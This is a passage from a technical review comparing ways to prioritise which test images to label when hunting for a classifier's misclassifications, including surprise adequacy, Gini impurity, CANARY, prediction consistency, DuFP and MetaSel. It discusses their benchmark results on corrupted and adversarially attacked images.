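| D | 87.90 | 88.02 | 88.13 | 87.77 |

### Differences in implementation

Ma and colleagues give a different formula for DSA. Their second distance starts at the new input instead of at A, which can reverse the order of two images:

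| Image | Distance to A | Distance to closest example of another class | Distance from A to B | Original DSA | Ma and colleagues' version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the boundary | 2.5 | 2.6 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Far from all training data | 10 | 11 | 5 | 2.00 | 0.91 |

The original formula ranks the unfamiliar image first, while their version ranks the boundary image first. If their program followed the printed formula, they tested a somewhat different method from the one that did well in 2026.

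They also used the activations of all neurons. In Kim and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, DSA detected images from one version of the basic iterative method with an AUROC of 0.717 using all neurons and 0.905 using the deepest layer they tested. That experiment measured attack detection, but Byun and colleagues' results for network B show that the choice of layers can also affect how well DSA ranks errors.

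*A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (2021) lists this sensitivity among the method's known weaknesses, along with running time that grows with the training set. Weiss and Tonella calculate that one configuration for MNIST could need more than 98 GB of memory. Their program can therefore compare inputs with only a random sample of the training set, which saves time and memory but can miss the closest examples.

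### The first labels and the whole queue

The studies in which DSA lost or tied measured its ranking over the whole test set, whereas Zhang and colleagues chose only 50 to 200 inputs in their main comparison. They also chose 500 to 1,000 inputs, at most 4%, from one set of 25,000 film reviews, where DSA found 610 errors on average and Gini found 356. Much of the conflict between the studies could come from how much of the ranking each one measured.

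Their mixture of MNIST and EMNIST digits resembles Byun and colleagues' data, yet DSA found 119.75 errors in the first 125 labels and Gini found 69. The mixture contains about 724 errors among 10,000 images. If DSA ranked 50 of those errors 500 places earlier than Gini did, and the average position of the rest were the same, its APFD would be only 0.003 higher. A method can therefore find far more errors in the first 125 labels and still have nearly the same APFD over the whole queue.

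Demir's results make it possible to check this on transformed images, because they include area ratios for both the first 100 labels and the whole queue:

| Network and data | Gini, first 100 | DSA, first 100 | Gini, whole queue | DSA, whole queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| LeNet-1, MNIST | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
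| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

On LeNet-1, DSA's advantage is much larger at the front of the ranking. But on ResNet-32, DSA is clearly worse than Gini at both depths, so the number of labels cannot be the whole explanation, and the dataset and network matter too. MNIST was the only image classification dataset in the 2026 study, so its recommendation of DSA is weak evidence for colour photographs.

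### Did DSA only recognise altered images?

On the attacked digits, DSA may have found errors mainly by detecting attacks. If LeNet-5 was as accurate on the ordinary half as on original MNIST, it misclassified about 98.6% of the attacked half. A perfect attack detector would then find about 123 errors per 125 labels, almost as many as the 125 DSA found.

Recognising corruption alone cannot explain the result on corrupted digits. The same calculation gives an error rate of only about 14.5% for the corrupted half, so choosing corrupted images at random would find about 18 errors per 125 labels. DSA found 115, so it must also have separated errors from correct predictions among the corrupted images.

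For film reviews, the model chooses the more likely of two classes, so if its probabilities are accurate, no prediction has more than a 50% chance of being wrong. At most about half of the reviews that a score ranks as most uncertain should therefore be errors. In the settings with the original reviews, the share was 48% to 55% for Gini and 93% to 99% for DSA. Reversing the model's answers on the reviews DSA ranked as most uncertain would make nearly all of them correct.

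That could happen if the activations contain information that the final layer uses badly. It could also happen if a program compared each test input with training examples of its correct class instead of its predicted class, which would leak the correct labels into the score. Nothing in the paper indicates such a mistake, and DSA's more modest results on original MNIST make it less likely. But the result is strong enough that someone should check the published code and repeat the experiment before testers rely on it.

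DSA also takes longer than Gini. It took 975 seconds in total to choose 200 images in each of the seven digit settings, while Gini took 25. The extra time matters little if it saves people from labelling many correctly classified images.

A score can find more errors but reveal fewer causes. On the attacked digits, all 125 images that DSA chose were errors, but they formed only 6.75 clusters on average. Gini found an average of 118.25 errors, which formed 16.5 clusters. Zhang and colleagues tested whether errors in the same cluster share a cause by retraining networks on part of one cluster. For digits, accuracy rose by an average of 67 percentage points on the rest of that cluster and 21 points on other clusters. The cluster counts are noisy, but the gap between DSA and Gini is large enough to suggest that DSA chose many similar errors, so a tester looking for different kinds of failure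 might learn more from Gini's selection.

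## Information that the output probabilities leave out

Probability scores rank confident errors late. A tester can find some of these errors by using the network's internal features, its predictions for altered copies of the image, or the predictions of other networks. Each source helps in some conditions, but the gains are often small, and some of the largest depend on labelled examples of the shift.

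None of this information identifies every error. When a misclassified image has the same features as a correctly classified one, an uncertainty score could separate them only by using altered copies of the images or another network.

### What confidence discards

ViT-B/16, a widely used image transformer, computes 768 features for each image, while confidence is a single number derived from them. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* points out that, from any starting point, confidence changes fastest in one direction in feature space. Small changes in the 767 directions perpendicular to it leave confidence almost unchanged. Two images can therefore differ in many ways that barely affect their confidence.

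ViT-B/16 computes 1,000 logits from its 768 features, so the logits can preserve all the information in the features. Information is lost when the softmax and the choice of the largest probability reduce the logits to a single number.

This is true of any single-number score, even one that ranked errors perfectly. The argument therefore shows that more information could be added, but not that it would help to find errors. The paper acknowledges this and uses experiments to find which feature measurements help.

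Most of the added signals turned out to repeat what confidence already measures. With a feature distance alone, comparing each image only with training images of its predicted class raised AUROC by 0.056 over comparing it with the whole training set. Combining the distance with confidence reduced that gain to about 0.002. The distance to the predicted class mostly measures how clearly the image belongs to that class, which confidence also measures. This may also partly explain why the feature distance in ShiftGuard added nothing.

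### How CANARY works

The paper's method, CANARY, tries to keep only the part of the features that confidence does not already cover:

1. Collect the features of the training images that the network classifies correctly, and find the directions in which they vary most.
2. Remove the 512 strongest directions. On ViT-B/16, this leaves 256.
3. For a new image, measure the distance from its remaining features to those of the 100th-closest training image in the predicted class. A long distance means that the image is unusual for that class.
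4. Compare the image's confidence and distance with those of correctly classified validation images, and combine the results.

Write s_m for the share of those validation images that are no more confident than the new image, and s_r for the share that lie farther away. The combined score is

w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r,

and a low value suggests an error. The weight w is the only number tuned for each network, using labelled clean images. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 on the five main networks.

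The weight w determines how far CANARY can move a confident error up the labeling queue. Suppose an image is more confident than 90% of the correct validation images but farther away than 99% of them. With w = 0.95, it gets the same score as an image of average distance at the 73rd percentile of confidence, so it is still far back in the queue. With w = 0.70, the equivalent percentile is the 17th, and a tester is much more likely to label the image.

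### CANARY's gains are consistent but small

The tests of CANARY covered five networks under 77 shifts: the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at five severities, ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are hard to classify, and ImageNet-R, which contains renditions of objects. CANARY matched or improved on confidence in 382 of the 385 combinations of network and shift, measured by AURC minus the lowest AURC possible at the model's error rate. It did so in 379 when measured by AUROC, where its largest loss was 0.0002.

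The average gains in AUROC are much less striking than the count:

| Network | Confidence, clean images | Confidence, shifted images | CANARY, shifted images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8783 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.0008 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8757 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 0.0012 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8714 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.0045 |
| Swin-B | 0.8607 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 0.0079 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8482 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.0088 |

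A gain of 0.0088 means that, out of 10,000 pairs of one misclassified and one correctly classified image, CANARY puts 88 more in the right order. On ViT-B/16, it puts only eight more in the right order. The count of 382 is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because 375 of the 385 combinations use corrupted versions of the same photographs.

The gain was larger where confidence ranked clean images less well. Of two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their fine-tuning, the one with the better confidence ranking gained 0.0008 and the other gained 0.0042. A tester can therefore use a labelled clean set to predict roughly whether CANARY is worth trying.

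The largest average gain for any network and dataset was 0.028, for EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-A, even CANARY's AUROCs were only between 0.56 and 0.71, so many misclassified images still appear late in the ranking. According to the paper, the method cannot detect a misclassified image whose features are typical of the wrongly predicted class.

The 19 methods compared with CANARY did not include the logit margin or confidence computed at a temperature chosen for the best ranking. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, Cattelan and Silva used such a temperature to raise the AUROC of confidence by 0.088 on clean images, ten times CANARY's gain on EfficientNet-B4. The models and images differ, but a fix to confidence that takes little compute might provide some or all of CANARY's benefit on the networks where CANARY helps most.

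It is also unclear whether the removal step matters. On Swin-B, removing 512 directions instead of none changed the combined AUROC by less than 0.001. The researchers argue that combining the distance with confidence makes the repeated information harmless. If so, a tester could skip the removal and use the ordinary distance within the predicted class.

CANARY requires no new training and adds about 50 microseconds per image, but it needs the training images and access to the network's features. The researchers did not test it on attacked images.

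### When altered copies repeat what confidence measures

The stability of a prediction under slight changes to the image also provides information. Kalita and Singh made six altered copies of each image, using a 2-degree rotation, more brightness, more contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score gives equal weight to the share of copies that keep the original class and to how little the confidence changes.

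A copy changes class only if its logits move far enough to overcome the original margin. The first pass already provides that margin, so the copies can add information only through the size and direction of the movement. Kalita and Singh prove that if this movement is unrelated to correctness among images with the same original logits, no score that also uses the copies can beat the best possible score based on the original logits alone.

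The theorem compares the copies with the best possible use of the logits, and the confidence score may not be the best use. The copies could therefore still improve on a badly flawed confidence score, even when they add no information to the logits.

A test of this idea divided each of 84 clean-data runs into ten groups of images with similar margins. Within these groups, the size of the logit movement separated errors from correct predictions with an AUROC of only 0.515. The logits moved by similar amounts for copies of correctly and incorrectly classified images, so the margin largely determined which copies changed class.

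This fits consistency's weaker results on clean images. Across 16 combinations of network and dataset in which only the last layer had been trained for the task, consistency had an average AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for confidence. Across 14 networks fully trained on CIFAR-10, the averages were 0.904 for consistency and 0.920 for confidence.

On clean data, the share of an image's copies that kept the original class was worse than the logit margin at identifying confident errors. Each run had about 600 predictions with confidence of at least 0.90, and about 15 of them were wrong. On these predictions, the share of copies had an AUROC of 0.508, compared with 0.773 for the logit margin.

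Averaging the probabilities over copies of an image worked better than counting disagreements. On the 14 CIFAR-10 networks, averaging over copies made with horizontal flips and two-pixel shifts gave a confidence score with an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for ordinary confidence. On a group of 13 other models, both scores had an AUROC of 0.865.

### When altered copies add information

Using copies of the image helped when noise had distorted the original logits. On the four noise types in CIFAR-10-C, consistency had an AUROC 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the logit margin. On blurred images, its AUROC was about 0.04 lower than the logit margin's. Over all 19 corruption types, consistency had an AUROC of 0.828, slightly below the 0.835 for confidence.

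Blurring a noisy image removes some of the noise, so if the prediction then changes, the noise probably caused the original prediction. A score based on the blurred copy alone had an AUROC of 0.878 on noisy images, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Kalita and Singh identified blur as the best single change after seeing these results, so a new experiment might show a smaller advantage.

They also trained a model to combine consistency with confidence. Its benefit on noisy images depended heavily on which labelled images they trained it on:

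| Labelled training images | Gain in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same type of noise | 0.13 |
| All corruptions except the type tested, including other noise | 0.067 |
| Clean images only | 0.009 |
| Other kinds of corruption, but no noise | 0.002 |

The plain consistency score needed no training, and it also beat the margin on noisy images. Kalita and Singh's conclusion that consistency features help only under a shift for which labelled examples already exist is therefore true of the trained combination but too strong for consistency in general. A tester who knows that a batch is noisy could use the plain score directly, but it is hard to know when to switch, since the same score does worse than the margin on blurred images.

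Consistency had a larger advantage over confidence under attack. On a mixture of clean images and images attacked by PGD with a budget of 2/255, consistency had an AUROC of 0.87 for detecting errors, compared with 0.32 for confidence. The attack made the model assign a high probability to the wrong class, but small changes to the attacked image often undid the attack's effect.

Kalita and Singh then gave the attacker knowledge of the score. The new attack tries to make the prediction wrong while also keeping the altered copies in agreement. These results are for attacked images only, with a budget of 4/255:

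| Emphasis on keeping copies in agreement | Attacks that changed the prediction | Consistency, AUROC for errors | Confidence, AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Moderate | 70% | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Strong | 6% | 0.86 | 0.50 |

Every image in this test is attacked, so a score cannot do well just by recognising attacks. The row with moderate emphasis is the most informative because the standard attack leaves very few correct predictions to compare with the errors. In these tests, the attacker could rarely change a prediction while keeping the copies stable. However, Kalita and Singh tried only one such attack, on four small networks, and a better one might do both.

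The method took 8 to 15 times longer than computing confidence because it ran seven passes per image, and on clean images the extra passes usually made the ranking worse.

### Combining ambiguity with atypicality

Li and colleagues developed DuFP, which replaces the output probabilities with two measures of an image's features. Ambiguity is how close the image is to another class relative to its predicted class. Atypicality is how far the image is from the training images of its predicted class.

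For classes of equal size, ambiguity depends on the ratio r/r*, and atypicality depends on r alone. Here r is the distance from the image to a nearby training image of the predicted class, and r* is the corresponding distance for the strongest rival class. Li and colleagues choose the nearby image by rank, for example the tenth closest, and use higher ranks for larger classes.

Suppose one image is at distance r = 0.2 from its predicted class and r* = 0.4 from the rival class, and another has r = 0.4 and r* = 0.8. Both are twice as far from the rival class as from the predicted one, so they are equally ambiguous. The second image is more atypical, so DuFP ranks it as more likely to be misclassified. Surprise adequacy also uses a ratio of distances, but it measures the second distance from a training image instead of from the new image.

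DuFP takes the logarithm of each measure, rescales it from 0 to 1 across the batch, and computes a weighted average. Li and colleagues chose the weights using a labelled validation set made up of 10% of the training data, and did not need labelled examples of corruption or attacks. Atypicality got a weight of 0.2 on most datasets and only 0.01 on ImageNet-100.

The table compares DuFP with the best of confidence, margin, entropy and Gini impurity on each set. The figures are APFD:

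| Data | Best single score, corrupted | DuFP, corrupted | Best single score, half attacked | DuFP, half attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.548 | 0.559 | 0.520 | 0.668 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.708 | 0.725 | 0.508 | 0.556 |
| SVHN | 0.878 | 0.900 | 0.504 | 0.658 |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.845 | 0.851 |

DuFP beat the best single score on every set, but by no more than 0.022 on corrupted images. On attacked images, it improved a nearly random ranking by about 0.15 on two datasets and 0.05 on CIFAR-10.

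The gains under attack may come mostly from recognising attacked images. If every attack on SVHN succeeded, a detector that put all attacked images first, in random order, would have an APFD of about 0.73. That is higher than DuFP's 0.658, even though the detector could not tell errors from correct predictions within the attacked half of the set or the unattacked half. One neuron-coverage method reached 0.694 on the same set, and Li and colleagues suggest that attacks happen to activate rare internal states.

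Because of the rescaling, one extremely unusual image can squeeze all the other atypicality values into a narrow range, which reduces their influence. Adding an unrelated image to a batch can therefore change the ranking of the others. Comparing each image with a fixed validation set, as CANARY does, avoids this problem.

DuFP ranked the three smaller image datasets in 11 to 35 seconds and ImageNet-100 in about five minutes, including the time to extract features from the training images. The single scores took less than 0.1 seconds.

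### Comparing the network with an ensemble

A second network can reveal an error if it does not make the same mistake. Demir, Betin Can and Surer used this idea in 2024 in a meta-model, a model that predicts another model's errors. Their meta-model combines the tested network's uncertainty with the number of ensemble members that predict a different class.

When an attack fools only the tested network, that network and the ensemble can both be confident, but all five ensemble members disagree with its prediction, which is strong evidence of an error. With five members, the number of disagreements can take only six values, so the uncertainty score is still needed to rank images with the same number.

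A logistic regression learns how much weight to give each input, so the tester needs the five networks of the ensemble and labelled images to train the regression. The count would be less useful if an attack worked on the whole ensemble, or if a transformation led all the networks to the same wrong class.

Demir reports that the meta-model outperformed existing methods. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2025), in *MetaSel*, independently tested it on corrupted images alongside nine other existing methods, including confidence, margin and Gini impurity. The meta-model found the most errors of the ten in 43 of 92 combinations of dataset, corruption and labelling budget. On some datasets and corruptions, however, it found less than 30% of the errors that a perfect ranking would have found with the same number of labels.

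### Comparing a fine-tuned network with its original

Teams often adapt a trained network to new conditions by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of images from those conditions. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues use both the original network and the fine-tuned one to predict which images the fine-tuned network misclassifies.

Their method, MetaSel, is a small neural network with these inputs for each image:

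- the logits of both networks and the differences between them
- whether the two networks predict the same class
- two scores, one from each network, for how closely the image resembles that network's training data

When the original and fine-tuned networks disagree about an image, this suggests that fine-tuning moved the class boundary near that image, where the new prediction may be unreliable. But the change may also have corrected a mistake. If the fine-tuned network is more accurate overall, it must be right more often than the original on the images where they disagree. MetaSel therefore has to learn from labelled images which kinds of disagreement indicate errors.

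MetaSel learns from the images used for fine-tuning, plus labelled test images from the original conditions that resemble the new ones. The fine-tuning sets contained 6,000 images for MNIST, 12,000 for Fashion-MNIST, 10,000 for CIFAR-10 and 20,000 for CIFAR-100. The fine-tuned network was trained on the images in these sets, so it probably makes fewer mistakes on them than on new ones. This could limit what MetaSel learns about errors.

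The main test used seven kinds of corruption, including noise, contrast and JPEG compression, but no rotation, translation or ordinary blur. For each budget, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues compared MetaSel with whichever existing method found the most errors. They report how much of the remaining gap to a perfect selection it closed:

| Share of images labelled | Average share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
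| 1% | 30.1% |
| 3% | 33.1% |
| 5% | 33.4% |
| 10% | 27.7% |

For example, if a perfect selection would contain 100 errors and the best existing method finds 80, closing 30% of the gap means finding 86. A single probability score was the best existing method in only six of the 92 comparisons, all on MNIST. MetaSel's advantage over the best single score must therefore be at least as large as these averages suggest.

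Unlike the single scores, MetaSel had the advantage of learning from thousands of labelled images with the same corruption as the test set. A team that has already fine-tuned its network will have these labels. Labelling 6,000 images just to train MetaSel would make little sense when a 1% budget on a 10,000-image test set is only 100 labels. The experiments did not include adversarial attacks.

### When a single score is the better choice

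Adding a signal to confidence can make a ranking worse. SIRC, an earlier method that CANARY tested, combines confidence with a measure of the size of an image's features. On ViT-B/16, its two versions lowered the average AUROC on shifted images from 0.854 to 0.836 and 0.847. CANARY also used its own formula to combine confidence with a different feature measure, kernel PCA reconstruction error. This lowered AUROC in six of eight tests, by up to 0.027.

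Combining scores can also have almost no effect. When Kalita and Singh added the agreement between copies to a model that already used confidence and the margin, AUROC on clean images rose by only 0.001. On corrupted images they generated themselves, AUROC stayed at 0.814 when they added both parts of the consistency score.

More elaborate methods do not reliably do better, either. Li and colleagues ranked the methods by APFD in up to 18 tests on images and text, and margin and entropy each had an average rank of 5.8. Apart from DuFP, the best newer method designed for finding errors was PRIMA, which also averaged 5.8 but could run in only nine of the tests. PRIMA creates many altered versions of both the images and the network, and it took 32 to 71 minutes on image sets that entropy ranked in less than 0.1 seconds.

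The labels and networks a method requires are usually a bigger obstacle for a tester than its running time. DuFP and CANARY need the original training images, the meta-model needs five more networks, and the neural-collapse method needs versions of the network saved during training. A tester who has only the finished network and a batch of unlabelled images can't use any of these methods, but can still compute the probability scores and run altered copies.
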